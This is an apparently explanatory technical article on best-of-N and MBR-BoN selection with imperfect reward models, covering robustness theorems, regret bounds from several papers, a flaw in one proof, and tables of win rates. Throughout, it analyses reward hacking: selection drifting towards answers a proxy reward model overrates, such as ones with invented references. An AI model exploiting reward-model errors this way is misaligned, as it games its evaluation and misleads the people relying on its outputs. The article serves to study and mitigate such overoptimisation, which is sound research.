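So similar answers must have similar errors. If the reward model overrates one answer by a point, it must overrate a close paraphrase by nearly as much. An error common to all the answers can be any size, since it would not affect the selection. The condition does not involve the reference probabilities, which Ichihara and colleagues suggest is one reason SRBoN-WD did better than SRBoN-KL in their tests.

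The objective in this second theorem has an additional term, the average error under the reference policy:

E_π[R − ε] + E_ref[ε].

Substituting the true reward R* = R − ε turns this expression into E_π[R*] − E_ref[R*] + E_ref[R]. The last term does not depend on π, so the operator maximises the worst-case improvement in true reward over an answer drawn at random from the reference policy.

With cosine distance as the cost, C and D in the example are 0.658 apart. At β = 2, the pairwise condition allows the reward model to overrate D by at most 1.32 points more than it overrates C. A larger error, such as a two-point bonus for invented references, falls outside the set. On this reading, β represents how much the operator distrusts the reward model.

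Some common reward model errors break the pairwise condition however large the pool is. For example, two solutions to an arithmetic problem may be identical except that one ends in 42, which is right, and the other in 43. Their embeddings are almost the same, so the distance between them is tiny. A weak reward model may give both the same score, and its errors on the two would then differ greatly because their true quality does. The condition would hold in such a case only if β were very large.

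Ichihara and colleagues did not check whether the errors of real reward models satisfy either condition. They suggest that SRBoN-KL may have performed poorly because the errors exceeded the theoretical limits. The theorems therefore show what the penalties protect against, but not whether reward hacking takes that form in practice.

### How much carries over to MBR-BoN

The theorems' guarantees do not apply directly to MBR-BoN, because it deterministically returns a single answer. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge this and leave an analysis of MBR-BoN to future research, but they think the theory helps explain its performance.

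A weaker guarantee for MBR-BoN follows from the pairwise condition in one step. If the condition holds, the error of y exceeds that of each other answer y′ by at most β · c(y, y′). Averaging over the pool and subtracting from the proxy rewards gives

R*(y) − average R* ≥ R(y) − average R − β · (1/N) Σ c(y, y′),

where "average" means the average over the pool. The right-hand side is the MBR-BoN score in its Wasserstein form, minus a constant. MBR-BoN therefore picks the answer with the best guaranteed advantage over a random candidate, at least as measured by this bound.

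The best guarantee may still be poor. In the example at β = 2, MBR-BoN returns C, whose reward is 0.125 above the pool's average and whose penalty is 0.367. Under the bound, C could therefore be as much as 0.24 points worse than a random draw. For SRBoN-WD, the same reasoning guarantees an improvement of at least 0.14. This guarantee can never be negative, because SRBoN-WD can always leave the candidates' probabilities unchanged, which guarantees zero. MBR-BoN lacks this option because it must return a single answer, and that is the main loss in moving from the theorems to the deterministic rule.

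This comparison covers only the worst case. If the reward model has overrated D by 1.2 points and the other answers not at all, C is the best of the four. The deterministic rule, MBR-BoN, then does better because it returns C every time, while SRBoN-WD returns D a quarter of the time. The theory does not cover this case, because errors of 1.2 and 0 break the pairwise condition between B and D, which are only 0.357 apart.

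### A missing condition in the proof

The proof of the theorem for SRBoN-WD relies on a classical result called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. It states that the Wasserstein distance between P and Q equals the largest possible value of

Σ P(y) f(y) − Σ Q(y) f(y)

over all functions f whose values at any two answers differ by at most c(y, y′). These functions become the reward errors in the theorem. The result requires a cost that obeys the triangle inequality: going from one answer to another directly may not cost more than going through a third. Ichihara and colleagues use cosine distance and do not mention this condition. The check that follows comes from working through their proof, not from a published critique.

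Cosine distance does not satisfy the condition. Take three answers whose embeddings point at 0°, 45° and 90°. The distance from the first to the second is 1 − cos 45° = 0.293, as is the distance from the second to the third. The direct distance from the first to the third is 1, which is greater than the sum of those two distances, 0.586.

Moving all the probability from the first answer to the third gives a Wasserstein distance of 1, because there is only one transport plan. But f can change by at most 0.293 on each step, so it differs by at most 0.586 between the first and third answers. The theorem's equality therefore fails here, since its two sides are 1 and 0.586.

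The early part of the proof is sound for any cost function c. It writes the distance in terms of two functions, f and g, with f(y) + g(y′) ≤ c(y, y′) for every pair (y, y′). The proof then replaces g with −f, but the best pair of functions need not have that form unless c satisfies the triangle inequality.

For any cost, the value obtained from f is still at most the Wasserstein distance, which is one half of the duality. The penalty is therefore at least as large as the worst damage the permitted errors can do, and the penalised objective is still a lower bound on the worst case. The inequality for MBR-BoN above is an instance of this and needs no correction. But the claim that the penalised objective equals the worst case fails, and so does the claim that the rule makes the best worst-case choice, which depends on it.

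This can change the answer selected. In the four-answer pool, the direct cost between C and D is 0.658, but the costs along the route through A and B sum to only 0.388. The pairwise condition must hold at every step of that route, so the errors of C and D can differ by at most 0.388β. If the lowest route costs replace the direct costs, C is the best single answer in the worst case for every β between about 1.2 and 39. But MBR-BoN, which penalises C's distance from D more heavily than the stated set of errors justifies, switches from C to B at β = 3.99.

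Larger pools can make the mismatch worse. Nine steps of 10° add up to a cosine distance of 0.137, compared with 1 for a direct move of 90°. If a pool contained answers all along that path, the theorem's condition would hardly allow the errors to vary. The effect is probably milder in real embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions, so 128 answers leave wide gaps. Still, the set of errors that the theorem covers depends on which intermediate answers the pool contains.

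Replacing cosine distance with either the angle between two embeddings or the chord, the straight-line distance between their endpoints when both are scaled to unit length, makes the theorem hold. The chord is 0.765 at 45° and 1.414 at 90°, so two 45° steps add up to more than the direct distance, as the triangle inequality requires. Cosine distance is half the square of the chord, and squared distances often violate that inequality. But either replacement would require an operator to compare every pair of answers, because an average chord or angle, unlike an average cosine distance, cannot be computed from an inner product with the mean embedding. Either change would also rank some candidates differently from the MBR-BoN that researchers have tested.

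### How many samples the average needs

So far the pool has stood in for the reference policy. A different 128 samples would give slightly different average similarities, and MBR decoding might select another answer. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues studied how fast this uncertainty shrinks as the number of samples grows in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025). They consider MBR decoding without a reward model and judge an answer by its expected utility against human-written texts.

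Let n be the number of samples and d the number of dimensions of the embedding. The regret is the difference in expected utility between the best possible answer and the answer that MBR decoding returns. If the utility is an inner product of embeddings, as cosine similarity is, their main theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ 3 √(log(1/δ)/n) + (36/n) √(d log d) + 2 · WD(P_human, P_model).

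The first two terms bound the error from using n samples in place of the model's full distribution. The first is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The last term is twice the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of human texts and the model's distribution.

The constants make the bound uninformative for pools of practical size. Utilities in this theorem lie between 0 and 1, so the regret cannot exceed 1. The MPNet encoder used in the MBR-BoN experiments produces 768-dimensional vectors, and with n = 128 and δ = 0.05 the first term is 0.46 and the second is 20. The second term alone stays above 1 until n reaches about 2,570. Ichihara and colleagues set d = 4 in their simulation, which keeps this term small. They acknowledge that they did not prove the bound is tight or run experiments on language tasks.

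For cosine similarity, a direct argument gives a more useful figure. An answer's average similarity to the pool is the inner product of its embedding with the pool's mean embedding, m̂. If the true mean is m, the error for any answer is at most |m̂ − m|, regardless of dimension. For n independent samples, |m̂ − m|² averages (1 − |m|²)/n. If |m|² is 0.8, about the value in the four-answer example, a pool of 128 has a typical error of at most 0.04. At β = 2, that is 0.08 reward points, enough to swap two candidates with nearly equal totals but not to make a clear outlier look typical.

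Both calculations concern the scores of answers the operator can choose. The theorem's proof also assumes that the candidates include the best possible answer, but a pool of 128 usually will not. The regret is then better understood as the shortfall from the best answer in the pool.

The paper also derives a bound for MAP decoding and concludes that MBR decoding tends to approach its optimum faster. That conclusion compares an upper bound on regret in utility, for MBR, with an upper bound on regret in probability, for MAP. The MBR bound is smaller only when n is large relative to d. With 768 dimensions and δ = 0.05, this would take about 138,000 samples even if the model matched the human distribution perfectly.

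The term 2 · WD(P_human, P_model) does not depend on n. (For cosine utility, WD can be computed with chord distance but not with cosine distance, which is too small to bound the change in utility.) Ichihara and colleagues show how the term would shrink with more training data, but only for a model that repeats texts from a random sample of human texts. They regard such a model as an informal worst case for real models. But a model trained on preferences may differ systematically from people, and more data of the same kind might not correct that.

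## When restraining a reward model should help

Robustness theorems show which reward errors a penalty guards against, but not how much true reward a selection method loses or whether another method would lose less. Four theoretical papers from 2025 and 2026 address those questions for best-of-N (BoN) and several alternatives. They disagree on whether BoN is good enough. None analyses MBR-BoN, but their results limit what its extra term can achieve.

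### Regret and coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that every answer has a true reward R* between 0 and some maximum R_max. The operator cannot observe R* and can only sample answers from the reference policy and read their proxy rewards. The regret of a selection method is the expected true reward of a good benchmark policy π* minus that of the method.

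Two quantities determine how small the regret can be. One is the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary answers,

ε² = E[(R(x, y) − R*(x, y))²], with y drawn from π_ref.

The other is the coverage coefficient, which measures how much more often the benchmark policy gives its answers than the reference policy does:

C = E[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from π*.

Suppose π* draws only from the best 1% of the reference policy's answers, in their original proportions. Each of those answers becomes 100 times as likely, so C = 100. A large C means poor coverage. If π* always returned the same long answer, C could be as large as e^300, so a useful benchmark spreads its probability over many good answers.

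Coverage matters because a small average error can hide a large error on rare answers. A reward model that is off by 0.2 on 1% of answers and exact on the rest has an ε of only 0.02. A policy that returns only answers from that 1% meets the full error of 0.2, which is √C times ε. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general. For any selection method and any attainable C of at least 16, there is a case with regret of at least

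¼ · √(C · ε²).

With C = 100 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.05 on a reward scale of 0 to 1. More samples do not lower it, because they add no information about true quality.

### How best-of-N compares with the limit

For BoN, Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound with two terms. Up to a constant factor, and once N is large enough relative to C,

regret ≤ R_max · C · log(R_max/ε) / N + √N · ε.

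The first term falls as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as the benchmark's. The second term rises, because BoN increasingly returns answers from the top of the proxy reward's range, where the errors may be concentrated. The size of the second term follows from the density of BoN's output, N·u^(N−1), which has a coverage coefficient of N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. At N = 128 the square root of this coefficient is about eight, so the average error on the returned answers can reach eight times ε.

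The best N balances the two terms and gives a regret bound proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, whereas the general limit is proportional to ε. If the reward model's error were ten times smaller, the limit would be too, but BoN's bound would shrink by a factor of only 4.6. Huang and colleagues call BoN suboptimal because they can construct cases in which its regret is no better than ε^(2/3) at any N.

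The loss disappears under a stronger assumption about coverage. Let C∞ be the largest value of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all answers, rather than the average. With N around C∞ · log(R_max/ε), BoN's regret is at most √(C∞ · ε²), up to a logarithmic factor. In the example of the best 1%, the ratio is 100 for every answer π* can give, so C∞ equals C and BoN matches the limit. But if π* concentrates on a few excellent answers, C∞ can be exponentially large while C stays small.

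### Pessimistic selection

BoN has one setting, N, which controls both how widely the operator searches and how much the operator trusts the reward model. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method they call inference-time pessimism. It aims to sample from the policy

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max(0, (R(x, y) − λ)/β),

where β is the regularisation strength and λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers below the threshold are never returned, and above it an answer's weight rises in a straight line with its reward. This policy maximises expected proxy reward minus β times the χ² divergence from the reference policy, which equals (C_π − 1)/2, where C_π is the policy's own coverage coefficient. The penalty therefore acts directly on the quantity that magnifies reward errors.

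The algorithm first draws N answers and uses their rewards to estimate λ. It then draws new answers one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. If it accepts none of N new answers, it draws one more and returns it. In the worst case, it generates about twice as many answers as BoN.

Suppose the reference policy can give only the four answers from the earlier example, A, B, C and D, each with probability 25%. Their rewards are 0.9, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5. At β = 0.1 the threshold is 1.2, and the pessimistic policy returns D 75% of the time and C 25%. At β = 0.5 it returns A 11% of the time, B 16%, C 31% and D 41%. These values of β are not comparable with those for MBR-BoN. D remains the most likely answer at every β, because the method uses only the rewards and cannot detect that D is an outlier.

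With β = ε/√C and enough samples N, the method's regret is at most a constant times √(C · ε²), which matches the general limit. This guarantee also holds for every larger N, so performance may decline from an unusually good start, but not below the guaranteed level. A KL penalty lacks this guarantee. Its weights, exp(R/β), grow so fast with the reward that the policy can miss the limit at every β, as earlier work by some of the same researchers showed.

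Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with checkable answers. With a small open reward model, BoN's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the pessimistic method's accuracy rose and levelled off. They also report that the pessimistic method reached a higher peak in several cases. However, a later paper that shares an author with this one reports that, in the same experiments, a well-tuned BoN mostly matched or beat the pessimistic method, or needed fewer samples to do as well.

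### Counting wins instead of reward

The later paper, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), concludes that BoN is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The two papers' theorems are compatible because they use different measures of success. Huang and colleagues measure expected true reward, whereas Sriraman and Block measure how often the chosen answer beats a random answer from the reference policy, with ties counting half.

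The choice matters when a few answers are far better than the rest. Suppose 99% of answers have true rewards between 0 and 0.1, and the other 1% have a true reward of 1. A method that always returns the best of the ordinary answers beats a random answer 99% of the time. One that always returns an exceptional answer scores 99.5%. The first method's regret is half a percentage point in wins but 0.9 in reward. Huang and colleagues' unfavourable cases for BoN depend on rare answers with large reward differences, and such answers barely affect the win rate.

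Sriraman and Block also replace the squared error with a pairwise error, ε_pw, the probability that the reward model puts two random answers in the wrong order. They argue that this suits reward models better, because developers train them on comparisons and BoN uses only the order of the scores. Multiplying every reward by ten changes the squared error but not the pairwise error or BoN's choice.

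Their measure of coverage is the excess mass E_M, the part of the benchmark policy's probability that exceeds M times the reference policy's. Up to a constant factor, the regret of BoN in wins is at most

N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = N / log(1/ε_pw).

Every method has a case where its regret is at least a constant times the smallest value of M · ε_pw + E_M. Apart from the logarithm, BoN with a well-chosen N therefore has the best possible worst-case guarantee, but it can still do poorly with some reward models. If the reward model misorders only one pair in 100, the first term passes 1 at N = 22 (taking the constant as 1), and the bound then guarantees nothing because regret in wins can never exceed 1.

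When answers are either right or wrong, the two papers agree. Expected reward and wins then differ only by a constant factor. The natural benchmark policy returns only correct answers, in their original proportions, so it raises the probability of each by the same ratio. For essays or advice, the operator has to decide whether a much better answer should count for more than a slightly better one.

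Both papers also agree that BoN gets worse if N is too large. Sriraman and Block propose drawing N answers and returning a random one from the best N/M. With M = 16 and N = 128, this means a random pick from the top eight. If M stays fixed, drawing more samples locates the top sixteenth of the reference policy's answers more accurately without making the selection stricter. The regret is at most a constant times E_M + M · ε_pw + 1/N. They also prove that the pessimistic method can do worse than this rule by any chosen factor when wins are the goal. Their paper contains no experiments.

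In the earlier illustration, where one answer in 200 is badly overrated, this rule stops the decline in true quality but does not remove the flaw. The overrated answers always score highest, so they make up 8% of the top sixteenth at any large N. Expected true quality settles at about 1.1, close to BoN's 1.0 at N = 16.

### Finding the right strength

All of these guarantees require a good choice of N, M or β, and the best choice depends on errors that the operator cannot see. Khalaf and colleagues propose measuring them on a sample. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a set of answers with both proxy and true scores, where the true scores might come from a larger reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. It converts each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1 and records the true reward r(u) at that percentile. The expected true reward of BoN is then

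∫ r(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, from 0 to 1.

Because this quantity has at most one turning point under their assumptions, HedgeTune can find the peak by solving for the N where its derivative is zero. For example, suppose that true reward equals the percentile up to 0.95 and is zero above it, so the reward model is right about 95% of answers but the top-scoring 5% are worthless. The integral is then N/(N + 1) · 0.95^(N+1), which starts at 0.45 for a single sample, peaks at 0.62 for N = 4 and falls to 0.39 at N = 16.

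HedgeTune also sets the strength of soft best-of-N, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(R/β) and is the sampled counterpart of SRBoN-KL. At the best β, the true reward of the returned answers has zero covariance with their proxy percentile. A higher β would give too little weight to useful differences in score, and a lower β would favour answers whose extra score reflects error. A third method, Best-of-Poisson, runs BoN with a random number of samples. When proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, it comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal KL-regularised policy at the same expected proxy reward.

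Khalaf and colleagues first tested the approach with artificial errors. They generated 60,000 answers to one summarisation prompt, scored them with a reward model, and defined the true reward as equal to that score except among the highest-scoring answers, where it fell as the score rose. When this reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-N with the best β achieved about 10% more true reward than BoN once N reached roughly 50.

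In a more realistic test, they used 800 AlpacaFarm prompts with 12,600 answers each. They trained very small proxy reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by AlpacaRM, an established reward model that served as the gold standard, and in some runs they corrupted a quarter of the labels. Where true reward rose and then fell, the tuned methods stopped at the peak. Where a proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, the best setting was to ignore the proxy and return an ordinary sample. The method's main drawback is that it needs true scores, though an operator without them can still use preference data to search for a good setting.

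### Adjusting the strength for each prompt

A single setting may suit some prompts and not others. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that the right amount of caution depends on how the proxy rewards for a prompt are distributed. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that the gap to the maximum follows

P(1 − R ≤ u) = u^(1/κ).

Hsu and colleagues use "heavy-tailed" for κ = 9, where the average reward is 0.9 and many answers score near the top. They use "light-tailed" for κ = 1/9, where the average is 0.1 and high scores are rare. This usage is unusual, since a heavy tail normally means that extreme values, such as very large reward errors, are more common than under a normal distribution.

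They start from a regret bound based on the same squared error as Huang and colleagues' bound, and compare exponential weights (soft best-of-N) with linear weights (pessimism). The bound favours exponential weights when high scores are rare, because an operator has to weight rewards strongly to find the few promising answers. When high scores are common, strong weighting increases exposure to error more than it increases expected reward, so the bound favours linear weights.

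Their method, Best-of-Tails, estimates κ for each prompt from the highest √N rewards in the pool and uses it to choose a penalty between the KL and χ² divergences. They tested three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, university-level maths and chemistry questions, and 512 competition maths problems. They also tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 805 AlpacaFarm prompts. They used four reward models and up to 1,024 samples. BoN and soft best-of-N often got worse at large N, and the pessimistic method stopped improving early.

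Best-of-Tails did best in some combinations, such as Mistral 7B with a 2-billion-parameter reward model on the competition problems. In others it only matched BoN or the pessimistic method. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 samples.

The theory behind the adjustment is weaker than the other papers' optimality results. It compares upper bounds on regret, but a method with a higher bound does not necessarily have higher regret. It also compares exponential and linear weights at the same regularisation strength, even though the same strength restrains them to different degrees.

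Another problem with the pessimistic baseline is that Hsu and colleagues write its weights as proportional to the reward, without first subtracting the threshold λ as Huang and colleagues do. Under this simplified formula, an answer with a reward of 1 is at most 1.11 times as likely as an equally common answer with a reward of 0.9, however small β is. With the threshold, a small enough β puts all the probability on the higher-scoring answer. If the experiments used the simplified formula, it could explain some of the early levelling-off.

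### What the bounds imply for MBR-BoN

Three of the four papers mention the work of Jinnai and colleagues only in passing, and Khalaf and colleagues only list regularisation among earlier remedies. Sriraman and Block include MBR-BoN in a group of methods that lack theoretical guarantees substantially better than BoN's. The papers' results still have some consequences for MBR-BoN that the papers do not derive.

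Huang and colleagues' lower bound on regret applies to any selection method, including MBR-BoN. However a method uses similarity, some combination of true rewards and reward-model errors will make it incur at least that much regret. MBR-BoN can therefore beat BoN only if real errors are more favourable than the worst case, for instance because overrated answers tend to be unusual.

If utilities lie between 0 and 1, MBR-BoN satisfies the same upper bound as BoN plus β, up to constant factors. No rule that picks one of N samples can make an answer more than N times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so the average error on the returned answers is at most √N · ε, as it is for BoN. The proxy reward of the chosen answer is at most β below the highest in the pool, which adds the β term. The bound limits the harm that a small β can do but gives no reason to expect a benefit.

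Sriraman and Block's pairwise error cannot provide such a bound by itself, because it depends only on the order of the rewards. Any guarantee for MBR-BoN must also depend on their size relative to β.

The alternatives in these papers weight or rank answers by proxy reward alone, so among equally common answers they never favour one with a lower reward. MBR-BoN can, because it also uses each answer's similarity to the other sampled answers. Whether this helps depends on how that similarity relates to true quality and to reward errors.

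### A Gaussian illustration

A simple model makes this dependence explicit. It is an illustration constructed here, not a result from any of the papers. For each answer to a prompt, let r be its true quality, with variance 1, and let e be the reward model's error, independent of r, with variance v. Let m be the answer's centrality, its average utility rescaled to variance 1. All three are jointly normal with mean zero. MBR-BoN then selects the answer with the highest

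s = r + e + βm,

where β is the number of reward points per standard deviation of centrality.

With normal distributions, the expected quality of the selected answer is the correlation between s and r multiplied by the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. The second factor does not depend on β, so the extra term helps exactly when it raises the correlation, which is

(1 + β·cov(m, r)) / √(1 + v + β² + 2β·(cov(m, r) + cov(m, e))).

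Differentiating at β = 0 shows that a small β raises the correlation exactly when

v · cov(m, r) > cov(m, e).

The extra term can help even if centrality does not predict quality, as long as overrated answers tend to be less central, which makes cov(m, e) negative. If the best answers are unusual, cov(m, r) is negative, and cov(m, e) must be negative enough to compensate. With v = 4 and cov(m, r) = −0.2, for example, cov(m, e) must be below −0.8. If an exploit is common in the pool, cov(m, e) is positive, and the extra term helps only if central answers are also sufficiently better.

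| Error variance v | cov(m, r) | cov(m, e) | β | Correlation with quality at β = 0 | Correlation at this β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.447 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.447 | 0.408 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.447 | 0.509 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.894 | 0.721 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.894 | 0.897 |

In the first row, centrality is unrelated to quality but negatively related to error. At N = 128, the expected quality of the selected answer rises from 1.16 to 1.30 standard deviations with the best β. The gain disappears at β = 2, and at higher β MBR-BoN is worse than BoN. In the second row, centrality is unrelated to both quality and error, so the extra term only adds noise, and expected quality falls to 1.06.

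In the last three rows, central answers are slightly better and reward errors are unrelated to centrality. A β of 1.3 gives a useful gain with an inaccurate reward model but does serious damage with an accurate one, for which even the best β, about 0.08, hardly improves on BoN. An operator who switches to a better reward model should therefore choose β again, even if the new model uses the same scale.

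### When larger errors are more common

The Gaussian model shows the trade-off in choosing β, but it cannot show true quality falling at large N. As in Gao and colleagues' simple case, quality and error contribute to a high score in the same proportions however high it is, so expected quality keeps rising with N as long as the correlation is positive.

The proportions change if a few answers have much larger errors. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of answers and 10 for the other 1%, and is independent of quality in both groups. The expected quality is then 1.9 at a proxy reward of 4, 0.3 at 6 and 0.1 at 8. Ordinary errors almost never produce a score of 8, so nearly every answer with that score comes from the 1%, where score and quality are only weakly related. As N grows, BoN is more likely to choose one of these answers, and the expected quality of its choice drops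 back towards the average. It falls below the average only if the overrated answers are also worse than usual, like the flawed ones in the one-in-200 example.

Khalaf and colleagues cite research by Kwa and co-authors showing that RLHF with a KL penalty can still lead to reward hacking when reward errors are heavy-tailed in the usual sense.

The MBR term can counter large reward errors only if the affected answers are also unusual, and only up to a certain size. If an overrated answer leads by 4 reward points but trails by 0.3 in average cosine, MBR-BoN rejects it only when β is above 13. At that strength, a difference of 0.05 in average cosine between two ordinary answers outweighs 0.65 reward points, so the rule also overrides much of what the reward model gets right. Average cosines can differ by at most 2, but heavy-tailed errors have no upper limit, so with enough samples some error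 will be too large for any fixed β to counter.

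## Simulations with a stronger reward model as the judge

Jinnai and colleagues used simulations to test whether MBR-BoN helps in practice. A weaker reward model, the proxy, scored the candidates, a selection rule picked one, and a stronger reward model judged the choice. Ichihara and colleagues repeated much of this work with more proxy reward models and reported a full table of win rates.

### The shared design

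Both teams took prompts from AlpacaFarm and hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public collection of conversations with human preference labels. hh-rlhf has separate subsets for helpfulness and harmlessness. They evaluated the rules on 805 AlpacaFarm prompts and 1,000 prompts from each hh-rlhf subset, and chose β on a further 1,000 prompts per dataset. A fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B generated up to 128 answers to each prompt. They applied every rule to the same answers, so differences in the results come from selection alone.

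The judge in the main experiments was Eurus-RM-7B, an open reward model that did well on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The first study used three proxies: OASST, SHP-Large and SHP-XL. The follow-up added PairRM, which compares answers in pairs, and RM-Mistral-7B, a much stronger proxy than the others.

Both papers measure a proxy's accuracy by its Spearman rank correlation with Eurus, computed over the 128 answers to each prompt and then averaged over prompts. A value of 1 means the two models rank the answers identically, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. On AlpacaFarm, Jinnai and colleagues report 0.32 for SHP-Large, 0.39 for SHP-XL and 0.40 for OASST, so all three proxies agreed only loosely with the judge.

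Jinnai and colleagues also found that the MBR objective tracks centrality about as closely on the hh-rlhf prompts as on AlpacaFarm. Its correlation with distance from the centre ranged from −0.57 to −0.84 for helpfulness and from −0.61 to −0.86 for harmlessness, depending on the number of principal components.

### Proxies with little training data

In a separate experiment, Jinnai and colleagues varied the proxy's accuracy by training 1-billion-parameter reward models on the first 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 comparisons in AlpacaFarm. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter gold model on all 9,600. The three proxies had rank correlations of 0.19, 0.33 and 0.36 with this gold model. BoN's gold score rose with N and then fell. They report that the decline began at N above 32 when training data were scarce.

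The correlations also varied widely. For the weakest proxy, the average was 0.19 and the reported spread was 0.26. If this is the spread across prompts and the distribution is roughly normal, the correlation was negative on about a quarter of the prompts.

With the same models, MBR-BoN outperformed BoN by a large margin when N was large and the proxy was poorly aligned with the gold model. With 4,000 comparisons, the two rules performed equally well. This is the cleanest evidence in either paper that the benefit depends on proxy accuracy, because little else changed between the runs. But the proxies and the gold model shared training data, so they may have learned some of the same mistakes.

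Average rank correlation isn't enough to predict whether regularisation will help. Regularisation brought no gain with the proxy whose correlation was 0.36, but Jinnai and colleagues report gains with OASST, whose correlation was 0.40. BoN uses only the top of the ranking, and two proxies with the same average correlation can differ greatly in how they rank the best responses.

### Choosing β with the judge's help

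Jinnai and colleagues tried values of β from 0.000001 to 20 and kept the one with the highest Eurus score at N = 128. The follow-up used a range of 0.0001 to 20. The table lists the first study's chosen values before the slash and the follow-up's after it.

| Dataset | SHP-Large | SHP-XL | OASST |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 20 / 20 |
| Helpfulness | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 20 / 15 |
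| Harmlessness | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 20 / 20 |

Regularisation strengths can be compared only for the same proxy, because reward scales differ. In the first study, SHP-Large needed forty times as much regularisation on harmlessness prompts as on helpfulness prompts. According to the follow-up, its correlation with Eurus was 0.09 on harmlessness prompts and 0.38 on helpfulness prompts, so tuning gave the reward less weight where it was less informative.

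For OASST, the β of 20 is the largest value in the search grid, so the best value may be higher. If it is, the experiments understate how well MBR-BoN can perform with this proxy. Raising β can't improve performance indefinitely, because MBR-BoN becomes MBR decoding at large β, and MBR decoding won only 36.0% of comparisons with BoN on AlpacaFarm. Neither paper shows where performance peaks between a β of 20 and that limit.

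When Jinnai and colleagues varied β with N fixed at 128, MBR-BoN had a higher gold score than BoN over a wide range of β values. Its proxy reward was necessarily lower, because BoN selects the response with the highest proxy reward.

They also repeated the tuning with smaller development sets and found that even 10 prompts gave a β close to the best one and a better score than BoN. This is plausible if performance changes slowly with β, because a slightly wrong choice would then lower the score only slightly. Needing so few prompts also makes tuning with human judges realistic. Only answers that are selected at some value of β need a judgement, which meant three of the four in the earlier example. Ten prompts might require a few dozen judgements, though human ratings could be noisier than a reward model's scores and so require more.

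### Win rates in fifteen settings

Jinnai and colleagues compared average Eurus scores and concluded that MBR-BoN did better than both BoN and MBR decoding in most settings. Ichihara and colleagues instead counted how often each rule's answer scored higher on Eurus than BoN's, with ties counting half. The table sorts their fifteen settings by the proxy's rank correlation with Eurus. MBR-BoN appears in their paper as RBoN-WD, and "Length" is a rule that favours longer answers.

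| Dataset and proxy | Correlation | Random | MBR | MBR-BoN | Length | RBoN-KL | SRBoN-WD | SRBoN-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 62.2 | 54.8 | 46.9 | 51.2 | 42.3 |
| Harmlessness, SHP-XL | 0.14 | 46.3 | 50.7 | 57.1 | 54.2 | 40.4 | 49.8 | 37.1 |
| AlpacaFarm, SHP-Large | 0.29 | 30.3 | 42.8 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 26.4 | 50.6 | 20.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, PairRM | 0.33 | 27.1 | 39.1 | 50.7 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 28.0 |
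| Helpfulness, PairRM | 0.34 | 23.3 | 40.0 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 24.3 |
| AlpacaFarm, SHP-XL | 0.35 | 29.4 | 40.8 | 49.0 | 50.2 | 26.2 | 49.5 | 18.7 |
| Harmlessness, PairRM | 0.36 | 28.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 30.4 |
| Harmlessness, OASST | 0.37 | 26.7 | 40.8 | 52.1 | 52.2 | 48.2 | 49.7 | 20.5 |
| Helpfulness, SHP-Large | 0.38 | 23.7 | 39.2 | 52.4 | 49.9 | 19.9 | 49.5 | 18.5 |
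| AlpacaFarm, OASST | 0.39 | 20.5 | 36.0 | 50.6 | 52.0 | 47.7 | 50.1 | 12.6 |
| Helpfulness, OASST | 0.39 | 23.6 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 52.7 | 44.9 | 50.4 | 13.4 |
| Helpfulness, SHP-XL | 0.50 | 15.1 | 33.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 | 13.9 | 49.6 | 11.8 |
| Harmlessness, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 7.1 | 14.8 | 49.9 | 51.6 | 47.4 | 49.9 | 5.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 3.0 | 13.0 | 49.9 | 50.8 | 48.6 | 50.1 | 4.7 |
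| Helpfulness, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.8 | 6.1 | 49.9 | 50.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 1.4 |

Each prompt contributes 0, ½ or 1 to a win rate, so the standard error on AlpacaFarm's 805 prompts is at most 0.5/√805, or about 1.8 percentage points. With 1,000 prompts it is at most 1.6 points. The error is smaller when a rule often returns the same answer as BoN, because those prompts are ties and always contribute ½. If the two rules differ on only a fifth of the AlpacaFarm prompts, the standard error is at most 0.8 points.

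MBR-BoN's win rates of 62.2 and 57.1 on the harmlessness prompts are far beyond sampling error. On AlpacaFarm, its win rates run from 49.0 to 50.7, which is consistent with no effect. The win rates of about 52 on the hh-rlhf prompts could be chance if the rules usually returned different answers. They are more convincing if ties were common, but the paper doesn't report the share of ties.

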